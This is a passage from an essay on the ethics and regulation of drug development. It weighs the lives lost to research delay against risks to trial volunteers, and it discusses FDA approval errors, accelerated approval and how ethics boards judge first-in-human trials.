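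Two differences remain even if the names don't matter. The investigators would inflict the injury on a volunteer themselves, and for other people's benefit, which gives them a special responsibility that they don't have towards everyone with the disease. The trial would also concentrate the risk on a few people. Fifty volunteers might each face a small chance of death so that thousands of patients can each gain a slightly better chance of life, and people reasonably object to that. Both differences justify strict limits on what a trial may do to its participants, but they aren't reasons to ignore the patients.

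Brassington argues that present suffering counts for more than future suffering, because the future "always comes at a discount". Chan and Harris disagree. They argue that someone who puts a slow poison into a reservoir does wrong even if it will kill nobody for two hundred years, and then kill everyone who drinks from it, because the victims need not be born yet to be wronged. They think probability matters, rather than distance in time. A rescue next year is less pressing than one today mainly because something may happen in between to make it unnecessary or impossible. They allow that a donation to research is less likely to save a life than the same sum given to Oxfam, but add that it might save far more lives if it succeeds.

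### Is medical progress optional?

The German-American philosopher Hans Jonas rejected the idea that society owes its members new treatments. He was responding to Walsh McDermott, a prominent American researcher, who told a meeting of doctors in 1967 that society has rights too, and that when its needs collide with an individual's rights "somebody has to play God". London (2022), in *Justice and the Egalitarian Research Imperative*, sees a similarity between McDermott's argument and one made at the Nuremberg trials, where a defence lawyer likened the Nazi doctors' experiments to military conscription.

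Jonas replied in 1969 that diseases such as cancer and heart disease are disasters for patients and their families, but that society survives the normal toll of disease quite easily. He concluded that medical progress is a noble but optional goal, that its pace is optional too, and that society has no right to press anyone into serving it. He made an exception for emergencies such as an epidemic that threatened society itself.

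If Jonas is right, the third premise fails, because a board that slows research deprives future patients of something good but not of anything they had a claim to.

When the press exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, Americans learned that their Public Health Service had watched about 400 Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them, and that an expert panel had voted in 1969, with one dissent, to continue the study. The rules that followed focused on protecting participants from researchers. London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this focus made Jonas's view the official one in practice, and that research ethics has since given little attention to what research is for.

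Jonas's argument looks weakest in its exception for epidemics. A woman who dies of breast cancer at 40 loses as much as one who dies of plague at 40. Saying that society flourishes "in every way" while the woman with cancer dies treats society as having a welfare separate from that of its members. According to London, Jonas and McDermott share this view of society and disagree only about how much it needs. McDermott would sacrifice some members for its sake, while Jonas thinks society is healthy enough not to need the sacrifice.

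London starts instead from the interests that every person shares. Whatever else people want from life, they need enough health, education and freedom to form plans and pursue them. A just society must protect those interests for everyone, and where its hospitals lack the knowledge to do so, it must do the research to gain it. London calls this duty the egalitarian research imperative. *The Common Good and the Egalitarian Research Imperative*, a chapter by London, sets two requirements for it: research must produce what a community's institutions need to serve its members fairly and efficiently, and it must be a voluntary scheme that treats everyone in it as free and equal.

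This gives the argument about delay a firmer footing than Harris's duty does, because it falls on governments and institutions, which can't claim to have met their duty by doing good in some other way. It also limits speed. MacKay notes in *Review of For the Common Good* that London wants drug trials to include people who represent the patients who will use the drug, even if development takes longer. London adds that the habit of protecting certain groups from research has left many of them, especially pregnant women, without good evidence about their own treatment. The habit is understandable after thalidomide, but it means that doctors learn about a drug's effects in pregnancy from patients who took it without the safeguards of a trial.

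London also denies that large benefits to many patients can outweigh a large risk to a few volunteers. MacKay finds this convincing for a single study but doubts that it is enough for choosing between studies. A funder with limited money who always put the worst-off first could spend it all on a few people who are extremely expensive to help. Somebody has to estimate how much good each project is likely to do, and health economists already make such comparisons for existing treatments.

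Jonas is still right that nobody may force people into a trial in the name of progress. London would agree, and so would Harris in nearly all cases. But this objection to conscription gives no reason to turn away willing volunteers or to leave their application unreviewed.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a working drug would prevent 3,000 of those deaths. A year's delay then leads to 3,000 preventable deaths. Savulescu's example of 100,000 deaths has the same form but assumes a cure.

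A board that is reviewing a first-in-human trial doesn't have a cure in front of it. It has a candidate, and about one candidate in ten ends up as an approved drug. If this one has average prospects, the expected cost of delaying it by a year is

0.1 × 3,000 = 300 lives.

There is a 90% chance that the delay causes no deaths, because the drug would have failed anyway, and a 10% chance that it causes 3,000. The expected loss is the average over these outcomes, or 300 lives. Since this drug is aimed at one particular disease, a success rate of one in fifteen may be a better guide, and the expected loss would then be 200 lives.

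Pinker's own essay supports the correction. As evidence that nobody can predict where biomedical research will lead, he lists cancer drugs that newspapers hailed as cures but that disappointed everybody. This is a good argument against banning research over remote dangers, and equally against counting an untested drug's benefits as certain. Savulescu grants that many promising lines of research have produced no cure so far, though he thinks even dead ends add to knowledge that saves lives later.

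The corrected figure is smaller, but it is still large compared with the risks to volunteers. In a trial with 50 participants, for example, a further year of animal tests might cut each participant's chance of dying from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. On average, the tests would save about half a life among the volunteers, but 300 patients would die because of the delay. Even a week's delay would lead to about six deaths. If boards only added up expected deaths, they would drop almost every precaution that takes time, including some that most people would insist on. To keep those precautions, a board needs the argument about what investigators owe to participants.

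The correction also does not help a regulator who defends a slow rule for all drugs, because such a rule delays the ones that work too. If the rule holds up one candidate for each of ten diseases like this one, the expected loss is again 3,000 lives.

The sum leaves out what the year might be used for. Suppose the drug, if it works, will save 3,000 people a year until something better replaces it, ten years after the earliest date it could go on sale. With a 10% chance of success, starting now would save an expected 3,000 lives (0.1 × 3,000 × 10). Waiting a year leaves nine years of use, so the two options are equal if the extra work raises the chance of success to 11.1%. A year spent finding the right dose, or the patients most likely to respond, could plausibly raise it that much. Savulescu and Pinker have the best case against time spent in a queue, which doesn't raise the chance of success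 at all.

The figure of 300 would be lower if the drug reached patients gradually, if a rival drug would have saved some of them, or if a year lost at the start delayed the drug's arrival by less than a year. Counting disability as well as death would raise it.

The discount also shrinks as evidence builds, which is why the decision at final approval is so different. Savulescu's example is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Pooled results from earlier trials already suggested that clot-dissolving drugs cut deaths by about a fifth. During ISIS-2, 238 more people died in the placebo group than in the group given the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. Savulescu objects that the organisers carried on largely to persuade doctors, when they could have taught them using the existing evidence. The organisers could answer that most doctors were not yet using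 the treatment, and that patients outside the trial would keep dying until those doctors were convinced. Both sides were counting deaths from delay, which by then needed very little discounting.

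## Two mistakes a regulator can make

A regulator makes a false approval when it allows a treatment that is harmful or does not work. It makes a false refusal when it blocks or delays a treatment that would have done more good than harm. It could avoid every false approval by refusing everything, or every false refusal by approving everything, so counting only one kind of mistake is a poor way to judge its performance.

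The two mistakes correspond roughly to type I and type II errors in statistics. Researchers running a drug trial start by assuming that the drug has no effect (the null hypothesis), then check whether results as good as theirs would be unlikely if that were true. A type I error occurs when a useless drug passes this test by luck, and a type II error occurs when a drug that works fails it. Researchers usually limit the chance of a type I error to 2.5%, then enrol enough patients to give a working drug an 80 or 90% chance of passing. This chance is called the trial's power.

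The labels type I and type II depend on which assumption the statistician starts from. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, reverse them, calling the approval of an unsafe drug a type II error. False approval and false refusal are also broader than these statistical errors. Approving a drug that works is still a false approval if its side effects outweigh its benefits, and taking two years to review a good drug is a false refusal even though no trial failed.

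The 2.5% is the chance that a useless drug will pass, though people often misread it as the chance that a drug that passed is useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, in trials with 90% power. Then 90 of the working drugs pass, and so do about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so one in five of the drugs that pass is useless. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3% of the drugs that passed would be useless.

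### Why false refusals are harder to see

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency, argues that reviewers have much more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a good one. If a new drug kills a child, the parents usually find out and journalists ask who approved it, but if a child dies because a drug is still under review, the parents may never have heard of the drug. The page also argues that mistaken approvals tend to be corrected, because injured patients complain and sue, while nobody complains about a drug they never had. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok says that people who die because they couldn't get a drug lie in an "invisible graveyard".

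The economists Viscusi, at Vanderbilt University, and Zeckhauser, at Harvard, distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. Approving a drug that kills is an error of commission, and failing to approve a drug that would have saved lives is an error of omission. They think that the FDA, like most people, gives errors of commission too much weight, partly from fear of blame.

In one of Viscusi's experiments, 91 American state judges imagined running a company that had to choose between two versions of a drug used in CT scans. The old version was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new version was one in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, and some thought it might be one in 50,000. The old version would probably kill 50% more people, but 57% of the judges chose it, mostly because they thought a familiar risk would bring fewer lawsuits. Judges are not drug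 regulators, and the choice was imaginary, but FDA officials have given similar reasons. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser trained some of them in decision analysis in the early 1980s, the most common objection to acting on estimated risks was that nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, tells a similar story. His team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the company applied, so the story is better evidence of the pressure on reviewers than of harm from delay.

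The victims of a false approval can be invisible too. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, made heart attacks more likely. Heart attacks are common, so doctors could not tell which patients would have had one anyway. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A drug that does nothing is even harder to notice. People noticed thalidomide's harm because the birth defects were so unusual, so the critics' contrast works best for rare and striking injuries.

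Even someone who doesn't care about blame has to decide how much worse it is to kill a patient than to let one die. Suppose a drug saves 15 of every 100 patients and kills 10 others, a net gain of five lives. A person who counts a death from the drug as 1.5 times as bad as a death from the disease would be indifferent between using the drug and not using it, because 10 × 1.5 = 15. Viscusi and Zeckhauser count the two deaths equally and choose whatever gives the patient the best chance of survival. That seems right for an informed patient who chooses the drug for their own benefit, but less convincing for a healthy volunteer, who takes the risk for other people.

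### What a year of waiting buys

Suppose a drug has a 0.6 chance of preventing 3,000 deaths a year and a 0.4 chance of causing 1,000. If the regulator approves it now, the expected gain is

0.6 × 3,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,400 lives a year.

The regulator could instead wait a year for a trial that will show whether the drug works. Waiting gives up the 1,400 lives that selling the drug would save on average that year. But after the trial, the regulator would approve the drug only if it works, which saves 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,800 lives a year on average, 400 more than selling it regardless. Since 1,400 ÷ 400 = 3.5, waiting saves more lives overall only if a bad drug would otherwise stay on sale for more than 3.5 years after the trial year.

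Waiting a year for the trial saves lives only if the result can stop the regulator from approving a bad drug. If the regulator would approve the drug whatever the result, the 1,400 lives are lost for nothing. The case for waiting gets stronger as the drug's prospects get worse. With only a 0.3 chance that the drug works, approving it now still saves 200 lives a year on average. Waiting a year loses those 200 lives but prevents an average of 700 deaths in each later year that a bad drug would have been on sale, so it saves lives overall if a bad drug would have stayed on sale for more than about three and a half months after that year. Below a 0.25 chance, approving the drug now causes more deaths than it prevents on average.

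The break-even point also depends on how heavily the regulator weighs harm. With the drug's chance of working back at 0.6, a regulator that counts each death caused by the drug as 1.5 deaths gives up 1,200 by waiting and gains 600 a year, so the break-even point falls from 3.5 years to two.

Waiting loses much of its value if the regulator can learn while the drug is on sale. If the trial runs anyway, and the regulator withdraws a bad drug on the day the results arrive, approving now is better by the full 1,400 lives. This is why Viscusi and Zeckhauser think regulators should prefer an uncertain drug to one with the same average risk but no uncertainty. Their example is a patient who needs treatment in two successive periods. One treatment is known to work half the time. The other's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the best estimate is also 50%. A patient who takes the known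 treatment twice can expect one healthy period. A patient who starts with the uncertain one and switches only if it fails can expect about 1.08. The gain comes from being able to switch, and it is much larger if thousands of later patients can use what the early ones learned. Viscusi and Zeckhauser insist that the early patients must themselves expect to benefit.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that a regulator that hardly ever withdraws a drug is almost certainly too strict. Of 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, companies withdrew 16. However, a low number could mean that bad drugs stay on sale, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that agencies dislike admitting mistakes and that patients grow attached to their medicines. Their example is the diabetes drug Avandia, which the FDA kept on the market despite evidence linking it to heart attacks. The example is now weaker,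 because the FDA lifted its restrictions on Avandia in 2013 after experts re-examined the main trial and did not confirm the extra risk. The case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a drug already on sale is bad.

Suppose patients can get the drug with a 0.6 chance without joining its trial, so the trial takes three years longer, and withdrawal takes another year. A bad drug would then stay on sale for four more years, and waiting would save 200 lives on balance (4 × 400 − 1,400). Vioxx was on sale for more than five years. Whether to approve early therefore depends on both the odds and how quickly the regulator will learn the truth and act on it.

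### How strict a trial should be

Researchers normally apply the 2.5% limit to a drug for mild anaemia and to one for pancreatic cancer, although a false refusal is far worse for the patient with cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to work out what the limit should be for each disease. They published the final version with the statistician Leah Isakov. Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a probability that the drug works, and it has four steps:

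1. **Put a cost on a false approval.** Patients take a useless drug with side effects. The cost is 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, based on US data about harm from medical treatment.
2. **Put a cost on a false refusal.** This is the severity of the disease with existing treatments, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
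3. **Add the costs of the trial itself.** Participants may take a toxic, useless drug. If the drug works, each extra participant makes everybody else wait a little longer.
4. **Choose the trial size and pass mark with the lowest average cost**, assuming a 50% chance that the drug works.

The pass mark has a simple formula. Statisticians summarise a trial's result as a score that averages 0 for a useless drug and some higher number, *d*, for a drug that works. If *R* is the expected cost of refusing a good drug divided by the expected cost of approving a bad one, the best pass mark is

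*d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*.

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, *R* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pass mark is halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, *R* is about 10 and *d* about 2.8, so the pass mark drops to 0.59, compared with the usual 1.96.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
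| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 2,374 | 1.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimate that the best limit on the false-positive rate is 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the 2.5% limit is far too strict for the deadliest cancers and a little too lax for milder ones.

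The assumed 50% chance matters a great deal. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it to 60% would raise the best error rate for pancreatic cancer to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail. They don't report what happens when the chance goes down, but their formula gives the answer if the other inputs stay the same:

| Chance that the drug works | Best type I error rate, pancreatic cancer |
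|---|---|
| 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 35% | about 14% |
| 20% | about 7% |
| 10% | about 4% |

Across all diseases, 50% is a reasonable guess for a phase 3 drug's chance of success, since a little over half pass. Drugs for pancreatic cancer have a much worse record. If their chance is 10%, the conventional limit looks only slightly too strict, even though the disease is one of the deadliest.

The harms assigned to each mistake are open to question too. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume the same harm from side effects for every drug, although cancer drugs are often very toxic. Doubling that harm has the same effect on the result as cutting the chance that the drug works from a half to a third. They also count the full severity of the disease as the harm of refusing an effective drug, as though the drug would cure it, but their statistics assume that it has only a modest effect. That makes refusals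 look worse than they are, especially for fatal diseases. The severity of prostate cancer is averaged over many men with slow-growing tumours, so it is a poor guide for judging a drug for men who are dying of it.

Tabarrok thinks the calculation understates the case for leniency, because regulators can correct a false approval later and because stricter trials cost more, which discourages companies from developing drugs. Both points are fair, but an easier test would also change what companies do. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies could profit from putting weaker candidates into large trials. The share of working drugs in trials would then fall, and so would the best error rate to allow.

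These objections do not refute the general principle that the limit should depend on the disease, the likely harm from the drug and the strength of earlier evidence, but the exact figures are much less certain.

### The drug lag

Critics in the 1970s accused the FDA of causing a "drug lag", in which Americans got new medicines later than people in other countries, or never. The clinical pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared the United States with Britain in 1974 and found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to choose from. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that regulators in four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the FDA.

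The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law. FDA approvals of innovative drugs had dropped from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. Peltzman used sales figures to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth, and concluded that the law cost consumers $350 million to $450 million a year and benefited them by about $100 million.

His critics replied that the decline began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had a similar decline, so regulation can't explain all of it. Drug companies may also have become more careful after thalidomide. Sales are also a poor measure of health, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well. Later economists still found some effect. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, estimated that regulation had cut the rate of new drug introductions by 60%.

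The best-known estimates of deaths from delay concern beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The FDA approved propranolol, the first one sold in the United States, in 1968, three years after Britain did. In November 1981 it approved another, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers had published the main trial. The FDA estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Gieringer (1985) applied those figures to the seven-month delay and estimated about 4,000 to 5,800 preventable deaths. Because Wardell had pointed to evidence of the benefit as early as 1974, Gieringer also estimated the deaths from a seven-year delay, at 45,000 to 70,000.

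The larger figure is hard to defend because it depends on treating the early evidence from 1974 as proof and assuming that doctors would have immediately started giving the drugs to every suitable patient. Gieringer concedes in a footnote that propranolol was already on sale, so American doctors could legally have prescribed it for this purpose throughout, though many were reluctant to use a drug for something the FDA had not approved. The seven-month figure is more credible because the trial had already provided proof, but it also depends on how quickly doctors would have changed their practice.

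Gieringer's wider estimate was that a one-year delay to all new drugs would cause 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths a decade. Gieringer based this on the fall in deaths from diseases such as stroke and tuberculosis between 1950 and 1977, asking medical experts how much of it was due to drugs. To estimate what regulation prevents, Gieringer looked at drug disasters abroad. The three largest involved a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 people, the diarrhoea drug clioquinol, which injured thousands of Japanese patients, and thalidomide. Gieringer argued that each could have caused as many as 10,000 deaths or serious injuries in the United States.

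The comparison suggests that delay did more harm than lax approval would have done, but it has two weaknesses. Gieringer admits that most of the fall in deaths came from drugs the FDA approved before 1962, when delays were short. And the disasters abroad don't account for the dangerous drugs that companies never submitted because they expected a strict review.

### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the FDA committed to review deadlines. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the median approval time for a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and for a priority drug from 14 months to about six. The share of new US drugs that reached American patients first rose from 28% before the act to 50% after 1997. The earlier drug lag is therefore weak evidence that the FDA is too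 slow today.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the act was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper limit on the harm was 56,000 years of life lost, which assumes the worst about every drug submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. The benefit estimate converts economic gains into years of life, so it has the same problem as Peltzman's work, which also used the market to measure health. The limit on harm also leaves out dangerous drugs that are still on sale.

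Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times. Because withdrawals are rare, the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, rushed reviewers may be missing problems, or they may leave the difficult applications until last.

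Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem. There were 61 new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 59 safety alerts, but only three withdrawals. Problems were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline, as Carpenter's team had found, but less common among those the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Fast review alone doesn't seem to be dangerous, perhaps because the quickest reviews go to drugs with the clearest evidence. A later safety problem also doesn't necessarily mean that approving the drug was a mistake, since most of these drugs were still worth having with a stronger warning.

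### Accelerated approval

AIDS activists made false refusals visible, because the patients knew they were dying and knew which drugs they were waiting for. On 11 October 1988 the activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. In 1992 it adopted an accelerated approval rule that covers serious diseases in general.

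Accelerated approval lets a company show that a drug improves a surrogate endpoint instead of showing that patients live longer or in better health. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that should predict benefit, such as tumour size. The company must then run confirmatory trials to show that patients do benefit. This saves years when the surrogate is reliable, as the amount of virus in the blood proved to be for HIV. But surrogates can mislead. Doctors used to give drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular beats predict sudden death. In a later large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

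*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examines 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted to cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, sometimes based on another surrogate measure, while 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were still undecided.

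The programme can be worthwhile even with a 43% success rate. In the worked example, approving at once saved lives on average whenever the chance of benefit was above 25%. But that threshold depends on how much patients could gain or lose, and many cancer drugs are toxic and extend life by only a few months. The example also suggests that slow confirmation is the programme's main weakness. In 2022, Congress addressed this by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and by making it easier to withdraw drugs that fail.

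### One trial or two

Until recently the FDA normally expected two adequate and well-controlled trials before it accepted that a drug works. Requiring a second trial greatly reduces the number of useless drugs that pass by luck. In the example of 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, about 22 useless drugs pass one trial, but fewer than one passes two. However, a second trial also causes more working drugs to be rejected. If each trial has 90% power, 10 of the 100 working drugs fail when one trial is required and 19 fail when two are. Patients also wait longer for the working drugs that pass if the trials run one after the other.

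Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence" from other sources. In June 2026 the agency published new draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), the draft makes the old exception the main route. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had announced the change in 2025 (Eglovitch, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, 2026). The FDA took comments until 22 September (Goodwin, *FDA revises draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness*, 2026). Most sponsors had already moved to a single trial, as the 2024 approvals show.

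Under the draft, a sponsor can rely on one trial in two ways. If it already has strong evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs that work in the same way, a sound trial is enough. Without such evidence, the trial must be "highly persuasive". It should include a broad range of patients, measure something that matters to them, such as death or irreversible damage, and have a clear result that holds up across subgroups and secondary measures. The early studies that justified running the trial can then serve as the confirmatory evidence. Since nearly every drug that reaches phase 3 has some early studies behind it, approval in these cases depends almost entirely on the one trial.

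The FDA's best argument is that two identical trials can share the same flaw. If both use a misleading measurement or exclude the sickest patients, the second will repeat the first's error. Two different trials are more informative, and the agency may still ask for a second when the first leaves out important groups of patients or provides too little safety data. A single trial with a much stricter limit, of about 0.06% (2.5% of 2.5%), would protect against chance results as well as two ordinary trials do, but not against an unnoticed flaw.

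The draft also allows error rates other than 2.5%. The FDA may accept a higher rate for a life-threatening disease with no good treatment, and it may insist on a lower one when scientists understand the disease or the drug poorly and success is therefore unlikely. Both considerations apply to pancreatic cancer, so the sponsor and the agency would have to agree on how far they offset each other. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a separate draft from January 2026 goes further by allowing some Bayesian trials without a fixed type I error rate if the sponsor and the FDA agree.

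### Whether to demand proof that a drug works

Some critics would go much further. Gieringer proposed that the FDA should stop deciding which drugs people may buy and instead make sure that patients know the risks. Tabarrok suggested that the agency could work like the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which rates products and leaves the choice to the buyer. Others would keep the safety requirement but no longer require proof of effectiveness.

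Craven (2025), in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval*, reports the case against dropping the effectiveness requirement, which the legal scholar Patricia Zettler and colleagues made in the medical journal *JAMA*. Their first point, which thalidomide's later uses illustrate, is that a regulator can't call a drug safe without knowing whether it works. They add that developing a drug takes years mainly because it is hard to find out whether it works, and that abolishing the requirement would not make this any easier.

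Critics reply that doctors and patients could find out whether a drug works after it goes on sale. Zettler and colleagues think this seldom happens. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and a company has little reason to finish a study that could destroy the drug's sales. Even when the FDA legally requires such studies, companies often do them badly, late or not at all.

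Based on Norstella's success rates, if companies could start selling drugs after phase 1, roughly six out of seven drugs on the market would be ones that now fail later. Some of those fail for commercial reasons, and a few are probably good drugs that failed by chance. But patients and doctors would have very little evidence for picking out the useful ones.

In the 1990s thousands of American women with breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. The drugs were already on sale for other uses, so doctors did not need the FDA's approval for the procedure. The doctors of one patient, Richard Zeckhauser's wife, Sally, put the risk of dying from the treatment at 4% and, when pressed, guessed that it would improve her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The couple decided that a net gain of six points was worth the ordeal, which was sensible on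 the numbers they had, and she recovered. Randomised trials were slow to recruit because women could get the transplant without joining one. When the trials were finally completed, most found that the transplant did not help patients live longer, so the doctors had a fair idea of the risk but were wrong about the average benefit.

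## How an ethics board judges risk in a first-in-human trial

Sally Zeckhauser accepted a 4% risk of death because her doctors thought the transplant would help her. Few people who join a first-in-human trial can expect that kind of benefit, and healthy volunteers have no illness for the drug to treat. The ethics board must still find the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits, so it has to decide what counts as a benefit and then estimate how likely it is.

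### Whose benefit counts

A direct benefit comes from the treatment itself, as when an experimental cancer drug shrinks a participant's tumour. A collateral benefit, such as extra examinations, a payment, or the satisfaction of helping, comes from being in the trial, whatever the drug does. Social value is what other people gain from the results.

An ethics board should not count collateral benefits, such as free scans, when it weighs a trial's benefits against its risks. If free scans could offset risk, a sponsor could make any trial acceptable by offering more of them. In *First-in-human HIV-remission studies* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser accepts that many people join trials for such benefits but insists that a trial must also produce valuable knowledge.

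Participants rarely benefit directly from first-in-human trials, so the board usually decides based on social value, which depends partly on how much the new treatment would improve on existing ones. Dresser's example is a treatment that would let people with HIV stop taking daily drugs. Current drugs keep many of them well, but they are expensive, have side effects and don't suit everyone, so a good alternative would be very valuable. The trial must also produce valid data that help researchers decide whether to continue, because otherwise the volunteers' risk would serve no purpose.

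An ethics board can seldom rely on direct benefit to justify the risk of a first-in-human trial, even when the participants are patients. In *A theoretical framework for early human studies* (2012), Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University in Montreal, describes early trials as a search for the limits within which a drug is useful. To find the lowest and highest useful doses, researchers have to give some people too little and others too much. To learn how long after a stroke a drug still helps, doctors have to give it to some patients too late.

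### Judging one procedure at a time

Suppose a cancer trial consists of a new drug, scans that the patients would have had anyway, and two liver biopsies to check whether the drug is reaching the tumour. The drug might help the patients, but the biopsies can't. A board that judged the trial as a whole could accept the risk of the biopsies because the drug might help, even though patients could have had the drug without them.

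The Canadian physician and philosopher Charles Weijer and others developed component analysis, in which the board judges each procedure by its purpose. If doctors use a procedure as treatment, it must compare well with the care the patient would otherwise get. If they use it only for research, they must make it as safe as the science allows, and the knowledge alone must justify the remaining risk. *Ethical Issues in the Development of Oncology Drugs* (Kimmelman, 2018) gives the standard for the trial as a whole, which is that the prospect of benefit to the patient or to science must justify the burdens.

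Component analysis works well for biopsies but less well for the experimental drug, because the result depends on whether the board classes the drug as treatment or research. David Wendler and Franklin Miller, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed dropping that distinction. Under their test, the board judges whether a procedure's risks exceed its likely benefit to the participant, given the alternatives. Any excess is a net risk, which must be justified by the knowledge the trial is expected to produce. The two methods agree for healthy volunteers, since everything in the trial is research. For patients, the net risk depends heavily on how likely the drug is to help them.

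### Why equipoise fits phase 1 badly

For large comparative trials, boards already have a standard called clinical equipoise, which means real uncertainty or disagreement among experts about which of the trial's options is better for the patient. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, trace the idea to the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, who proposed it in 1987. If the profession is divided, a doctor with a hunch that the new drug is better can still let a patient's treatment be chosen at random without knowingly giving anyone inferior care. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* points out that equipoise is necessary but not sufficient, because the doctor must still judge whether the trial suits the individual patient.

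Phase 1 has no accepted standard of this kind. *Extending Clinical Equipoise to Phase 1 Trials Involving Patients* (Anderson and Kimmelman, 2010) examined whether equipoise could supply one and found unresolved problems. One is that no expert has seen the drug tested in a person, so experts have very little to disagree about. Another is that participants don't all get the same treatment. In the traditional design for cancer drugs, three patients take the lowest dose, and if they tolerate it, the next three take a higher one. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) notes that many participants may then get too little drug to have any effect. Experts who expect the first dose to do nothing aren't in equipoise between that dose and a treatment that works.

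Equipoise applies better to patients who have run out of effective treatments, because their only alternative is relief of symptoms. But joining can still leave them worse off, since an experimental treatment can cause side effects or disqualify them from a later, better trial.

Heynemann and colleagues conclude that boards shouldn't expect first-in-human trials to meet clinical equipoise. In *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, Kimmelman (2026) replies with a broader version of equipoise, which requires experts to disagree about some decision, such as whether to keep developing the drug, and to agree that a well-run trial would probably settle it. For example, some may think the drug promising and others expect it to fail, even though almost nobody thinks it is ready for ordinary patients.

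Kimmelman argues that researchers learn most per participant when opinion is about evenly split. In information theory, likewise, the answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when the odds are even, but only about 0.3 bits on average when one answer is 95% likely.

Under this version, a board can ask what decision the trial will inform and what result would make the sponsor stop. But an even split can't be the whole standard, because it ignores what is at stake. A drug with a 5% chance of stopping motor neurone disease is probably worth testing, even though another headache pill with a 50% chance of working may not be.

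### Estimating clinical promise

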